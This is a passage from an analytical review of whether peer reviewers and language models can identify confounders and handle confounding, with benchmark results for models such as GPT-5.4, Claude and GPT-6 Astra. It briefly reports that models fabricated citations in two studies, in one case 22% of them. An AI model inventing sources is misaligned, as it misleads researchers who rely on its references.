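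Reviewers may also check a paper less carefully when they like its result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of the same trial, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and showed no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave the positive version higher marks for methods, and were more likely to recommend publishing it. If reviewers treat observational studies the same way, they would be least watchful when confounding has produced an impressive effect. In 1991, a halving of heart disease with a plausible mechanism was such a result.

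### Do experts agree with one another?

If experts agreed on which variables matter, a tester could at least use their shared opinion as the right answer. The best-known test of whether they agree is a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave the same records to 29 teams of analysts. Each team estimated whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine didn't. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread, and the teams' ratings of the quality of one another's analyses didn't explain it either.

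The variety in the alcohol studies may partly reflect differences in which variables were available, but here every team had the same ones. The teams chose different statistical models as well as different covariates, though, so the study can't show how much of the spread came from disagreement about confounding.

The analysts may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. If coaches tend to put darker-skinned players in positions where players commit more fouls, position is a mediator. Analysts could then be right to adjust for it if they wanted to compare players in the same position, or to leave it out if they wanted the total difference.

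Reviewers of medical evidence judge confounding in a more structured way. ROBINS-I, the standard tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies of treatments, divides bias into seven domains, the first of which is confounding. Reviewers list the important confounders in advance. Raters then check whether each study dealt with them and judge the risk of bias to be low, moderate, serious or critical.

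Even with this structure, raters often disagree. Minozzi and colleagues (2019) and Jeyaraman and colleagues (2020) both tested the tool and reported low reliability between raters. Those results are for the tool as a whole, and agreement on confounding in particular is hard to interpret even when researchers measure it.

One reason is that most observational studies deserve a poor rating for confounding. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

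kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90% of studies "serious" and the rest "moderate", at random and without reading them. They will agree on about 82% of the studies (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa will be about zero. If they read the studies and agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. When most studies get the same rating, raters can therefore agree often by chance alone, and kappa can be low even if they nearly always agree.

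The other reason is that a rating doesn't show which confounder the rater had in mind. Two raters might both call a study of alcohol and heart disease "serious", one because it ignored income and the other because it ignored former drinkers. Kappa would count this as agreement, though the two problems need different fixes.

### What the replication crisis does and doesn't show

The replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings don't hold up when someone repeats the study, offers only indirect evidence to fill these gaps. In 2015 a large collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. If reviewers let so many unreliable findings through, they might let confounded ones through as well.

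Replication rates are poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Many of the repeated psychology studies were randomised experiments, so confounding wasn't the main worry. Small samples and selective reporting are more likely to explain the failures. The newer SCORE programme covers a wider range of social and behavioural science, but its teams either repeat studies with new data or re-run analyses on the original data, and neither procedure is designed to detect confounders.

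A faithful repeat of a confounded study should find the same association, because the confounder is still there. The hormone studies replicated consistently before the trials contradicted them.

Re-running an analysis can also miss confounding. Murray and Hernán repeated a 1980 analysis that compared deaths among men who took their placebo as directed and men who didn't, and found much the same gap. By the usual standards, they successfully reproduced an effect that almost certainly doesn't exist. The gap shrank only when they changed the analysis.

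Repeating a study can expose confounding if the confounder affects the result differently in the new setting. If better-off women took hormones in one country and poorer women took them in another, confounding by wealth would bias the two results in opposite directions. But replication teams usually try to stay close to the original study, which makes such a difference less likely.

### The missing experiment

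There is no reliable figure for how often people catch confounding, because few experiments have planted a confounder in an observational study and counted who notices it. The closest human baseline comes from errors planted in a report of a randomised trial, where a single reviewer reports about 30% of the major ones after a little under two hours' work. Precision is unknown, because researchers counted the planted errors that reviewers found but didn't check whether their other complaints were correct.

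If a model found 60% of the missing confounders in a set of observational papers, it would be wrong to call it twice as good as a human reviewer, because the model's figure and the reviewers' figure would come from different kinds of paper and different kinds of error.

A better experiment could borrow Emerson's two-version design. Half the reviewers would read a study of coffee and lung cancer that adjusts properly for smoking, and the other half would read the same study without that adjustment. Suppose 70% of the second group complain that the study failed to deal with smoking, but so do 25% of the first. Raw recall would be 70%, but at least some of those reviewers would probably have made the same complaint about any study of coffee. The difference of 45 percentage points is a better measure of how many noticed the missing adjustment. Researchers could also give models the same two versions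 and compare them with people on both recall and false alarms.

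## Can language models name the right confounders?

In 2024, Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence giving a good example of a confounder in studies of hormone therapy and the heart. Its first answer was "socioeconomic status", which is the standard one. Catalog of Bias and others had already published that answer, so GPT-4o could have produced it without understanding cause and effect.

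Language models can usually name plausible confounders. When Xiang and colleagues asked four models for three unmeasured confounders per study, all four did so, though some of the suggestions were weak. An author who receives such a list needs to know which items to ignore, so a more useful test mixes real confounders with variables that aren't confounders and counts how often a model labels each kind a confounder.

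### The Coronary Drug Project test

Huntington-Klein and Murray built a test of whether language models can pick out the right confounders, based on a trial in which men who took their placebo outlived men who didn't. Their 172 candidate variables included those that experts chose in 1980, 2016 and 2024. The rest were variables that the 2024 experts had dropped for lack of evidence, or that no study had ever chosen, such as blood type and hair loss.

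In tests run between October and December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview answered two kinds of question about confounders. The direct question was whether a given variable confounded the effect of "medication X" on death among patients assigned to take it, some of whom didn't. The indirect version had separate questions about how the variable was related to taking X and how it was related to death. Claude and GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and o1-preview answered each once.

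| Model | Called confounders, direct question | Called confounders, indirect questions | Linked to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| o1-preview | 59% | 94% | 100% |

The indirect figures are high partly because the scoring was lenient. A variable counted as a confounder if the model linked it to both pill-taking and death, even if the model labeled the links as only statistical. The heart scan in the M-bias example would have counted as one, although adjusting for it creates bias.

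The high acceptance rates are a problem because the models also accepted many variables that experts had rejected. When asked indirectly, Claude accepted 65% to 74% of these variables, compared with 80% to 86% of those that experts had chosen. (These ranges can't average to 90%, so they may cover only variables that Claude accepted in all ten runs.) Huntington-Klein and Murray conclude that there is a signal, but that it is too weak for choosing confounders in a real study.

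When asked directly, all three models accepted most of the 1980 list, but only GPT-4o accepted at least half of the variables added in 2016. Those additions were illnesses and medicines recorded during the trial, including angina and heart failure. Adjusting for them removed most of the remaining placebo gap, yet two of the three models left most of them out.

The models' answers are partly excusable because the question omitted the facts that X was a placebo and that the patients had survived heart attacks. With an active drug, heart failure that develops during treatment could be a mediator, and a careful epidemiologist might hesitate over it too.

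### Moving "not sure" to the top

Language models can change which variables they call confounders when the answer options are reordered, though the order shouldn't matter. Huntington-Klein and Murray classified variables by whether each model called them confounders never, sometimes or always. When they moved the "not sure" option from the bottom of the list to the top, 37% of the variables changed category for Claude and 66% did for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, 16% of the variables went from never to always or the reverse.

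Repeating a question also changed the answers. When asked indirectly, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in all ten runs for only 40% of variables and split about evenly on another 23%. Claude was more consistent, giving the same verdict in all ten runs for 76% of variables.

When the researchers told the models to answer the direct question without reasoning first, Claude accepted more variables and GPT-4o accepted fewer. Claude accepted every variable on the 1980 list, but also every variable that the later experts had dropped and nearly all those that no study had chosen. GPT-4o accepted no more than half of any group. Users therefore can't apply one correction to all language models for a tendency to say yes or no, because the tendency depends on the model and the wording.

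Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that where models and experts disagree, they can't prove the experts right. Some of the supposed non-confounders look debatable. The list includes cigarettes per day, insulin use and forgetfulness, and forgetfulness could plausibly affect whether a man takes his pills. Some of the models' false alarms may therefore be reasonable answers. But that doesn't explain why models call a variable a confounder when "not sure" is the last option and not when it is the first, since the order of the options has no bearing on whether the variable is a confounder.

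All three models tested are about two years old, and later models may well be more consistent. Huntington-Klein and Murray offered their code so that others could rerun the test, but nobody seems to have published a repeat on the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 series.

### Multiple sclerosis and HIV

Two tests from 2026 used somewhat newer models and different expert lists.

IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, had narrowed 160 candidate variables to 28 confounders for studies of drugs for relapsing multiple sclerosis. Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 to list the confounders for a comparison of two of these drugs (*General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, presented in May 2026). Claude found 89% of the 28, with a precision of 43%. If precision is defined in the usual way,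 Claude listed 25 of the confounders and about 33 other variables. Gemini found only 43% of the 28 and missed important biomarkers. Together, the two models fabricated 22% of their citations.

The false alarms are again debatable. Claude named insurance status and time since the last relapse, both of which IQWiG had explicitly excluded. A recent relapse could plausibly influence both the choice of drug and the risk of another relapse. IQWiG may have had good reasons to exclude it, such as overlap with another variable, but Claude could hardly have known them, so its precision score partly measures how well it guessed IQWiG's rules.

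The study also tested Regulaido, a specialised tool that retrieves information from regulatory databases. It matched Claude's recall and named no excluded variables. Wiehe and colleagues work for Pharos Labs, which appears to make the tool. If the databases contained IQWiG's working paper, the tool could also have retrieved the answers from it. Other groups would need to test it on a question that no regulator has settled.

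The second test is easier to interpret because the models chose from a fixed set of variables. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) used data from a randomised trial of HIV drugs, so nothing confounded the treatment's effect. But Li and Wei wanted to know how much of that effect worked through a patient's count of CD4 immune cells at 20 weeks. Common causes of that count and the later outcome can confound the answer. Experts had chosen ten of 24 clinical variables to adjust for.

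| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 13% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 91% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 57% |

Li and Wei describe the GPT models' precision as moderate, but it looks less impressive because naming every variable would give a precision of 42% (10/24) and a recall of 100%. GPT-5.4 typically named about fifteen variables, of which roughly nine were on the experts' list and six or seven weren't. This is clearly better than chance, but GPT-5.4 still accepted about half of the variables that the experts had left out.

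GPT-5.4 did better on the two covariates that the researchers considered essential, the CD4 count before treatment and earlier use of HIV drugs, including each in 92% of its runs. Missing either would probably do more harm than adding a few redundant variables. Adding a collider can also do harm, but a single precision figure counts it as the same mistake as adding a redundant variable.

### Fifteen diagrams for statins

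A model that draws a whole causal diagram has to supply both the variables and the connections between them. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, prompted GPT-4o and o1 to draw diagrams for a hypothetical study of statins and cardiovascular disease. They ran four styles of prompt on GPT-4o and one on o1, three times each, producing 15 diagrams.

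They judged completeness against a standard American risk score that predicts a person's ten-year chance of cardiovascular disease. After they merged some items, the score had seven components: age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. None of the 15 diagrams included race, but seven included all the other components. Some runs also supplied references, and in one run four of the ten sources didn't exist.

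A risk score is an odd standard for judging confounders, because it lists what predicts the outcome, whereas a confounder must also influence the exposure. Aziz and Brookhart themselves begin by distinguishing prediction from causal inference. The score works better for statins than one might expect, because American doctors have used it to decide who should get the drug, so its components can affect prescribing. It would be a poor standard for a study of vitamin pills and heart disease, for example, because people buy vitamins without anyone calculating their risk.

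Even for statins, the score is a poor measure of whether a diagram includes the right confounders, because it only measures recall against a short list. Many of the diagrams included exercise, diet or income, which could affect both who takes a statin and who gets heart disease, but they earned no credit for completeness. A diagram also lost no points for including variables that didn't belong.

Aziz and Brookhart treat the missing race variable as a serious fault that would probably bias results. Whether leaving race out causes bias depends on the rest of the diagram. If race affects statin use and heart disease only through income, access to care and blood pressure, adjusting for those three would block the paths through race. But a reader can't check this reasoning if the diagram leaves race out, and in research on health disparities, race could be the most important variable.

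Six diagrams, including all three from o1, omitted cholesterol. This omission is harder to excuse because high cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing statins and a cause of heart disease. Cholesterol may have caused errors because statins also lower it, which makes it a mediator as well as a confounder. One of GPT-4o's diagrams had arrows in both directions between statins and cholesterol, a loop that a directed acyclic graph can't contain. The solution is to draw cholesterol twice, once before the prescription and once after, and adjust only for the first.

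### Twenty scenarios with no effect

*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026), a benchmark based on a large American health survey, tests whether models will conclude that no causal relation exists, which an expert list can't show. In August 2026 the paper reported results for nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and the much older GPT-4o. The correct answer was "no causal relation" in 20 of the 80 scenarios, and every model claimed a causal relation in at least one of those 20.

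Gao and colleagues call this a universal failure and conclude that the models lack genuine causal reasoning. But a model that usually answers correctly can easily fail at least once in 20 attempts. If it answers each no-effect scenario correctly with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − q²⁰.

| Accuracy on each scenario | Chance that a model fails at least one of 20 | Chance that all nine models do |
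|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 64% | 2% |
| 90% | 88% | 31% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time would therefore fail the test more often than not. Nine such models would be unlikely to all fail, which suggests that at least some were less accurate than that. However, the last column assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. They may not, since a single ambiguous scenario could make all nine fail. The headline result is compatible with anywhere from 9 to 180 wrong answers out of 180.

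A strict rule might still make sense for a tool that people will use without checking its output. A critic that infers causal links too readily may accept a spurious effect, or it may wrongly link a variable to both exposure and outcome and report a confounder that isn't there.

The benchmark provides even less information about confounders. It included confounder identification as a task but scored it only as pass or fail and left it out of the main composite score, so the composite score does not show whether a model can name the right confounders.

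### A famous graph with eight variables

Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the same over-eagerness when they tested six models in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*. They used the Asia network, a small textbook graph about lung disease with eight yes-or-no variables, including smoking, a visit to Asia, and breathlessness. For each pair of variables, they asked each model how likely a direct causal link was, and then separately how likely it was that there was no such link. They recorded the model as uncertain if the two answers conflicted or were too close to call.

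Most of the models found the real arrows but added others, so their recall was higher than their precision. Patel and colleagues call this "optimism bias". One common mistake was an arrow straight from smoking to breathlessness, when in the graph smoking acts only through disease. That error is fairly mild, since smoking does cause breathlessness and an extra arrow only allows for a direct effect. Some models made the worse mistake of linking variables that have no clinical connection.

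GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring close to 1.00 on precision, recall and every other measure, and DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly as high. These results contradict the paper's summary that precision was low "across the board". Taken alone, they would suggest that the strongest models had solved the problem.

However, Asia is one of the best-known graphs in the field. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised it. They supplied only the dataset's name and list of variables, and asked for the arrows. The answer for Asia was perfect, with an F1 score of 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if the model finds every arrow and invents none.

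| Graph | F1 from the name and variables alone |
|---|---|
| Asia, Cancer and Earthquake (small, well known) | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 0.49 |
| Child | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.36 |
| Four graphs from recent research | 0.00 |

The models must have contained some information about the new subjects, despite the zeros. One of the four graphs concerned Alzheimer's disease, and a method that builds up a graph by questioning a model about one variable after another scored 0.54 on it, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Srivastava and colleagues read the drop as a sign that success on famous graphs overstates what models can do in new research.

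Memorisation probably explains only part of the drop. The Alzheimer's graph has more variables and arrows than Asia, and its correct answers are less certain. Five experts drew it and disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. A human specialist who had never seen the graph would also have lost marks. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on Asia could reflect real ability, but a test on that graph can't separate ability from memorisation.

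Recalling known facts is a legitimate way to name confounders. A doctor who names smoking as a confounder of coffee and lung cancer also relies on memory, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that a model could save scientists time just by recalling known relationships. The problem comes when a tester treats recall of a particular answer key as evidence of skill on questions that have no answer key. The confounder that overturns a result is often one that nobody has written about for that exposure and outcome.

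A prompt can also reveal the answer. When Patel and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini only the variables' names, it scored 0.29 on their version of F1. With descriptions that included causal hints and information about confounding, it scored 0.84, slightly better than the larger GPT-4.1. Patel and colleagues added the hints openly, to measure their effect. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that much of the earlier literature reports favourable results partly because the prompts supplied true causal knowledge. An author asking about an overlooked confounder couldn't provide such a hint without already knowing the answer.

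Language models can fail to identify the right confounders even when they have already seen the answers. Before their main test, Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o and Claude about the Coronary Drug Project by name. Both models mentioned confounding in the placebo group, although the question hadn't, and listed many of the variables from the 1980 analysis. But when asked about the same variables one at a time, without the trial's name, the models could barely distinguish the ones experts had chosen from the ones they hadn't.

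### A critic for instrumental variables

Models may do better when they criticise a specific proposal. Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IV Co-Scientist* with instrumental variables, which should be related to the outcome only through the exposure. A good instrument lets researchers estimate an effect despite unmeasured confounding, but data can't fully test the assumptions it relies on.

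The system uses several copies of a language model in different roles. One proposes instruments and another proposes confounders. Two critics then check each instrument, one for whether it could affect the outcome by a route other than the treatment, and the other for whether it is independent of the proposed confounders. The system keeps an instrument only if it passes both checks.

The researchers tested this on five instruments that specialists have discredited. Rainfall, for example, was once used as an instrument to estimate how a country's economy affects civil conflict, but rain can affect conflict in other ways. Across five models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, QwQ and two sizes of Llama 3.1), the proposers suggested the discredited instrument in 21 of 25 cases. The critics did better, catching either 16 of the 25 or 9. The count is uncertain because the results table's caption and its arrows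 imply opposite meanings for the same symbol. According to the accompanying text, the critics often caught the flaw, which fits 16 better.

The independence check became stricter as the number of proposed confounders increased. Sheth and colleagues judged it too weak with one confounder and too strict with ten, when it rejected plausible instruments, so they settled on five. This is a practical problem for any automated critic, because asking for more possible objections will usually produce more rejections, whatever the quality of the proposal.

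They then let the system find instruments for new questions and asked an economist to review the results. The economist found the critics' reasoning and choice of confounders generally sound. But the accepted and rejected instruments often differed in generality rather than validity. The accepted ones tended to be broad and little debated, while the rejected ones were more specific and had often drawn criticism.

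For the effect of poverty on cholesterol, GPT-4o's critics accepted a state's minimum wage as an instrument and rejected its tax credit rate for low earners, although both are state policies that raise poor families' incomes. For the effect of national income on health, they rejected historical death rates among colonial settlers, a much-debated instrument, and accepted distance to a port. But ports might also affect health in other ways, such as by bringing in infections or medicines. The critics may have been rejecting instruments that people had already criticised in print. If so, the critics would be least useful for a new idea. One expert's opinion is weak evidence for that, but it fits the pattern in the memorisation tests.

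### How much is a yes or a no worth?

In most of these tests, the stronger models accept a large share of the variables that experts chose, but also many that experts didn't. How informative a model's answer is depends on the gap between those two rates. If the model accepts a share r of real confounders and a share f of other variables, a yes multiplies the odds that a variable is a confounder by r/f, and a no multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f).

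Suppose that one candidate variable in five is really a confounder, and take the experts' lists as correct.

| Model and test | r | f | Chance of being a confounder after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, indirect questions (2024) | 83% | 70% | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4, HIV trial (2026) | 88% | about 50% | 31% | 6% |

The two tests used different variables and prompts, so the table doesn't show how much models improved between them. In both, the model answers yes so often that a yes is only weak evidence of a confounder, while a no is more informative. An author with 50 candidate variables, ten of them real confounders, could use answers as good as GPT-5.4's to discard about 21, including roughly one real confounder. Of the 29 left to examine, about 20 would not be confounders.

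## Do models handle confounding correctly when given data or a study design?

After listing likely confounders, an author still has to decide which ones to adjust for and then run the analysis. Several benchmarks test these later steps by giving a model a causal diagram, a dataset or a description of a study and asking a causal question whose answer testers can grade.

### Puzzles that supply the diagram

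Two of the older benchmarks, CLadder (2023) and Corr2Cause (2024), test deduction. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes CLadder as a test of formal causal reasoning on synthetic graphs. A CLadder-style question might state that social position affects both hormone therapy and heart disease, give the risk of heart disease in each group of women and the size of each group, and ask whether the therapy lowers the risk. To answer, a model has to identify the back-door path and put the numbers into the adjustment formula.

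Corr2Cause removes familiar subject matter. According to *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), it asks models to infer causal relations from statements about correlation, so that they can't simply retrieve common sense. Suppose A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and B are independent. If there are no other variables, A and B must both cause C, because a chain or fork through C would make A and B correlated. If an outside variable could affect both A and C, we could no longer be certain that A causes C, so the puzzle has a solution only because its rules exclude unmeasured confounding.

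Models may also rely on the subject matter when it is available. *CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) cites a test by Yu and Zhou in which accuracy fell sharply when meaningful variable names were replaced with anonymous ones, although the causal task stayed the same.

### A drug that helps overall and harms everyone

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that supplies simulated data from which the model must work out the causal diagram. Its 75 questions and 75 datasets are divided among 15 challenges. Two of these, Simpson's paradox and selection bias, make up the confounding category. In Simpson's paradox, an association reverses once the analyst compares like with like.

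One Simpson's paradox dataset has three columns: a patient's age group, whether the patient took a drug, and whether the patient recovered. The drug looks helpful overall but is harmful in both age groups. These invented numbers show the pattern:

| Recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 240 of 300 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Old | 40 of 100 (40%) | 135 of 300 (45%) |
| All patients | 280 of 400 (70%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

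In the easiest version of the question, the model is told to adjust for age, the confounder, and asked whether Simpson's paradox is present. In the hardest, it is asked only whether the drug causally affects recovery. For full marks, a model must recognise the confounder, find the harm within each age group, and conclude that the overall comparison is misleading. A model that reports only the 15-point benefit scores zero.

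Du and colleagues tested ten models in two ways. In one, the model read the raw data and answered directly. In the other, it wrote Python code, saw the results and then interpreted them. These are some of the scores for the confounding category, as a percentage of the available marks:

| Model (tested 2025) | Answering directly | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 47% |
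| DeepSeek-chat | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 5% |

Code helped seven of the ten models and hurt the three smallest, at least two of which often wrote code that failed. Much of the gain probably came from more accurate arithmetic. Each dataset has more than 500 rows, and without code a model has to count recoveries in four subgroups by reading the rows, which is a poor test of whether it understands confounding. The scores with code are therefore more informative, and even on those the best model lost more than a third of the marks.

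The ten models did worse on selection bias, averaging 11% without code, compared with 31% on Simpson's paradox. Like the drug data, an example dataset for selection bias has three yes-or-no columns: disease A, disease B and hospitalisation. The analyst should adjust for age in the drug data but not for hospitalisation, which is a collider. A model that always splits the data by the third column would therefore get the drug data right and the hospitalisation data wrong. Some of the gap in scores may come from the marking, since full marks for selection bias also required a stated assumption and a valid correction method.

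Scores fell as the hints disappeared. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini with code scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest. The gap might overstate how much the models relied on hints, because the easy versions also specify what the answer should include, such as confidence intervals. But even in the hardest version of the drug question, the confounder is fairly easy to find, because age is the only column besides the drug and recovery.

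Names can mislead a model as well as help it. Du and colleagues simulated data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". Under each name, the drink was beneficial in one case and harmful in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. All three models were right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing.

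The models also raised a false alarm about confounding. Given real data on research grants in the Netherlands, every model tested either attributed the different success rates of men and women to gender bias or brought up Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues found that the differences were consistent with chance. The mistake is understandable, since the paper that originally analysed the grants, *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands*, also concluded that gender played a role.

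Newer models may be less easily misled by variable names. Leban and Sun changed the story and the variables' names in their own tasks while keeping the diagram, data and correct answer fixed, and found that sufficiently strong models gave stable results.

### Choosing a strategy and specifying it

Real studies have far more than three columns, and adjustment is only one way of dealing with confounding. CausalReasoningBenchmark, in its February 2026 version, has 173 questions about 138 real datasets, which come from 85 research papers and four textbooks. For each question, a model must choose among five strategies:

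- adjusting for recorded variables
- using an instrumental variable
- difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one
- regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as narrow winners and losers of an election
- analysing a randomised trial

It must then fill in the details, including which variables to control for, and estimate the effect.

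One question is how voting in a November 2007 local election affected the chance of voting in a primary the following January. People who care more about politics are more likely to vote in both, even if voting is not habit-forming. But the researchers had sent randomly chosen households mailings that encouraged them to vote. The correct answer uses the mailing as an instrument, and the estimate applies only to people whose turnout the mailing changed.

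Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5 with reasoning. It usually chose the right strategy, but got the whole design right in only 52 of the 173 cases.

| Part of the design | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 95% |
| Details particular to the strategy, such as the instrument | 88% |
| General strategy | 84% |
| Treatment | 80% |
| Control variables | 70% |
| Causal quantity | 61% |
| Everything | 30% |

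The drop from 84% to 30% partly reflects the requirement that all six parts of the design be right. If errors in the parts were independent, a model with these scores would get all six right about 24% of the time (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.61), slightly less often than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's most common error was in the causal quantity, which specifies whether the effect applies to everyone, to the people who received the treatment, or only to those whose behaviour an instrument changed. That error matters, but it isn't a failure to deal with confounding. If the causal quantity weren't checked, the score for the whole design would be somewhere between 30% and 70%.

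Choosing control variables is closer to what a critic of confounding needs to get right. A model passed this check if it included every variable on a minimal list and none on a list of harmful ones, such as mediators and colliders. GPT-5 failed in 52 cases. It left out a needed variable in 36 and included a harmful one in 17, so one case involved both errors.

GPT-5 under-adjusted about twice as often as it adjusted for something harmful. This is a little surprising, because models asked to judge candidate confounders by name tend to accept too many. The scoring explains some of the difference, because it doesn't penalize redundant but harmless controls. It may also be easier to call a variable a confounder when asked about it than to include it unprompted when writing an analysis.

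GPT-5's estimates were better than its designs. Its estimate fell inside the reference analysis's 95% interval 82% of the time, and the two analyses found significant effects in opposite directions in only two cases. Either many of the design errors made little difference to the estimates, or the intervals were wide enough to include the estimates anyway. A critic who objected to every flawed design would often raise a flaw that barely changes the result.

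In 39 of the benchmark's questions, the correct strategy is simply to adjust for recorded variables, as most of the hormone and alcohol studies discussed earlier did. All 39 come from textbooks, which weakens the benchmark as a test of confounding because GPT-5 may well have seen the examples in training, as models had seen the famous causal graphs. Even so, GPT-5 chose the right strategy in only 30 of them and got the full design right in only 11.

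Sawarni and colleagues also acknowledge that they accept only one design per question as correct, though several might be defensible. The teams that analyzed the red-card data chose different sets of covariates, so most of them would have failed a test that accepted only one set.

### Declining to give a number

An effect is identifiable if the causal diagram and unlimited data on the recorded variables would be enough to determine it. When an unmeasured confounder makes that impossible, the correct response is to say that the data can't answer the question. Benchmarks built from published studies hardly ever test whether a model does this, because researchers seldom publish problems they couldn't solve. In the sources Leban and Sun used to make their benchmark realistic, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable.

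CausalDS generates its own problems, called scenes. Each scene has a hidden diagram, simulated data, and a story describing how the variables affect one another. In one, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the soil below affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for, or that the effect isn't identifiable. The target was for 10% of scenes to have an effect that isn't identifiable.

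The correct answer is that the average effect across all fields is not identifiable. The subsidy could serve as an instrument, but using it to estimate that average requires a further assumption that the diagram doesn't include, for instance that irrigation does the same damage everywhere.

In July 2026, Leban and Sun reported results for six agents on an exam of 100 scenes. This table covers the questions with right-or-wrong answers. The last column includes every case where the effect wasn't identifiable or the agent abstained.

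| Model | Correct when it answered an answerable question | Correct about whether to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 of 17 | 7 of 18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 17 of 21 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 16 |

Gemma was as accurate as GPT-5.5 on answerable questions but far worse at recognising unanswerable ones. The counts are small, and two more correct answers would have put Claude level with GPT-5.5 in the last column. But the difference between the two columns is large for every model except GPT-5.5.

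Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered every question in the identification category, which covers questions such as whether an effect is identifiable or which variables form a valid adjustment set. Its six mistakes about abstaining must therefore have come in other kinds of task, which include estimating an effect and answering counterfactual questions. It seems that a model can answer correctly when asked whether an effect is identifiable, yet fail to take identifiability into account when asked something else. This is worrying in a critic, because an author who asks a model to check an analysis may never ask directly whether the effect is identifiable.

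The models' 95% intervals were also too narrow. When Leban and Sun asked for intervals around an effect, even Claude's, the best, contained the true value in only five of seven cases.

An expanded version of the paper covers twelve models and adds a harder exam of 200 scenes. On the original exam, GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should have, while several other models that were nearly perfect on answerable questions abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Astra's result is the clearest sign of progress among these benchmarks. On the harder exam, Astra again led because of its abstentions, though several open-weight models beat it on the answerable questions.

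The harder exam also revealed the opposite error, calling an identifiable effect unidentifiable. GPT-5.5 made this error more often than it missed an effect that really was unidentifiable. The error is similar to objecting to every study that "unmeasured confounding may remain", but here the testers know when the objection is wrong.

### Agents that can run experiments

An agent that can set the exposure itself can avoid confounding. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use this ability well, using ACED-Bench, a two-part benchmark published in October 2026.

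In the repair part, the output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen. The agent can run up to 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix, and it has about 25 controls to choose from. Each system contains a trap, such as a hidden cause that makes a useless control look effective. The benchmark assigns causal roles to realistic variable names at random, so the agent can't infer a variable's role from its name.

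An agent passes if its fix recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and it also explains the cause well enough. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The fixes alone were more often right:

| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
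| Confounding reverses the apparent effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Selection distorts the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Two separate causes, both needing a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |

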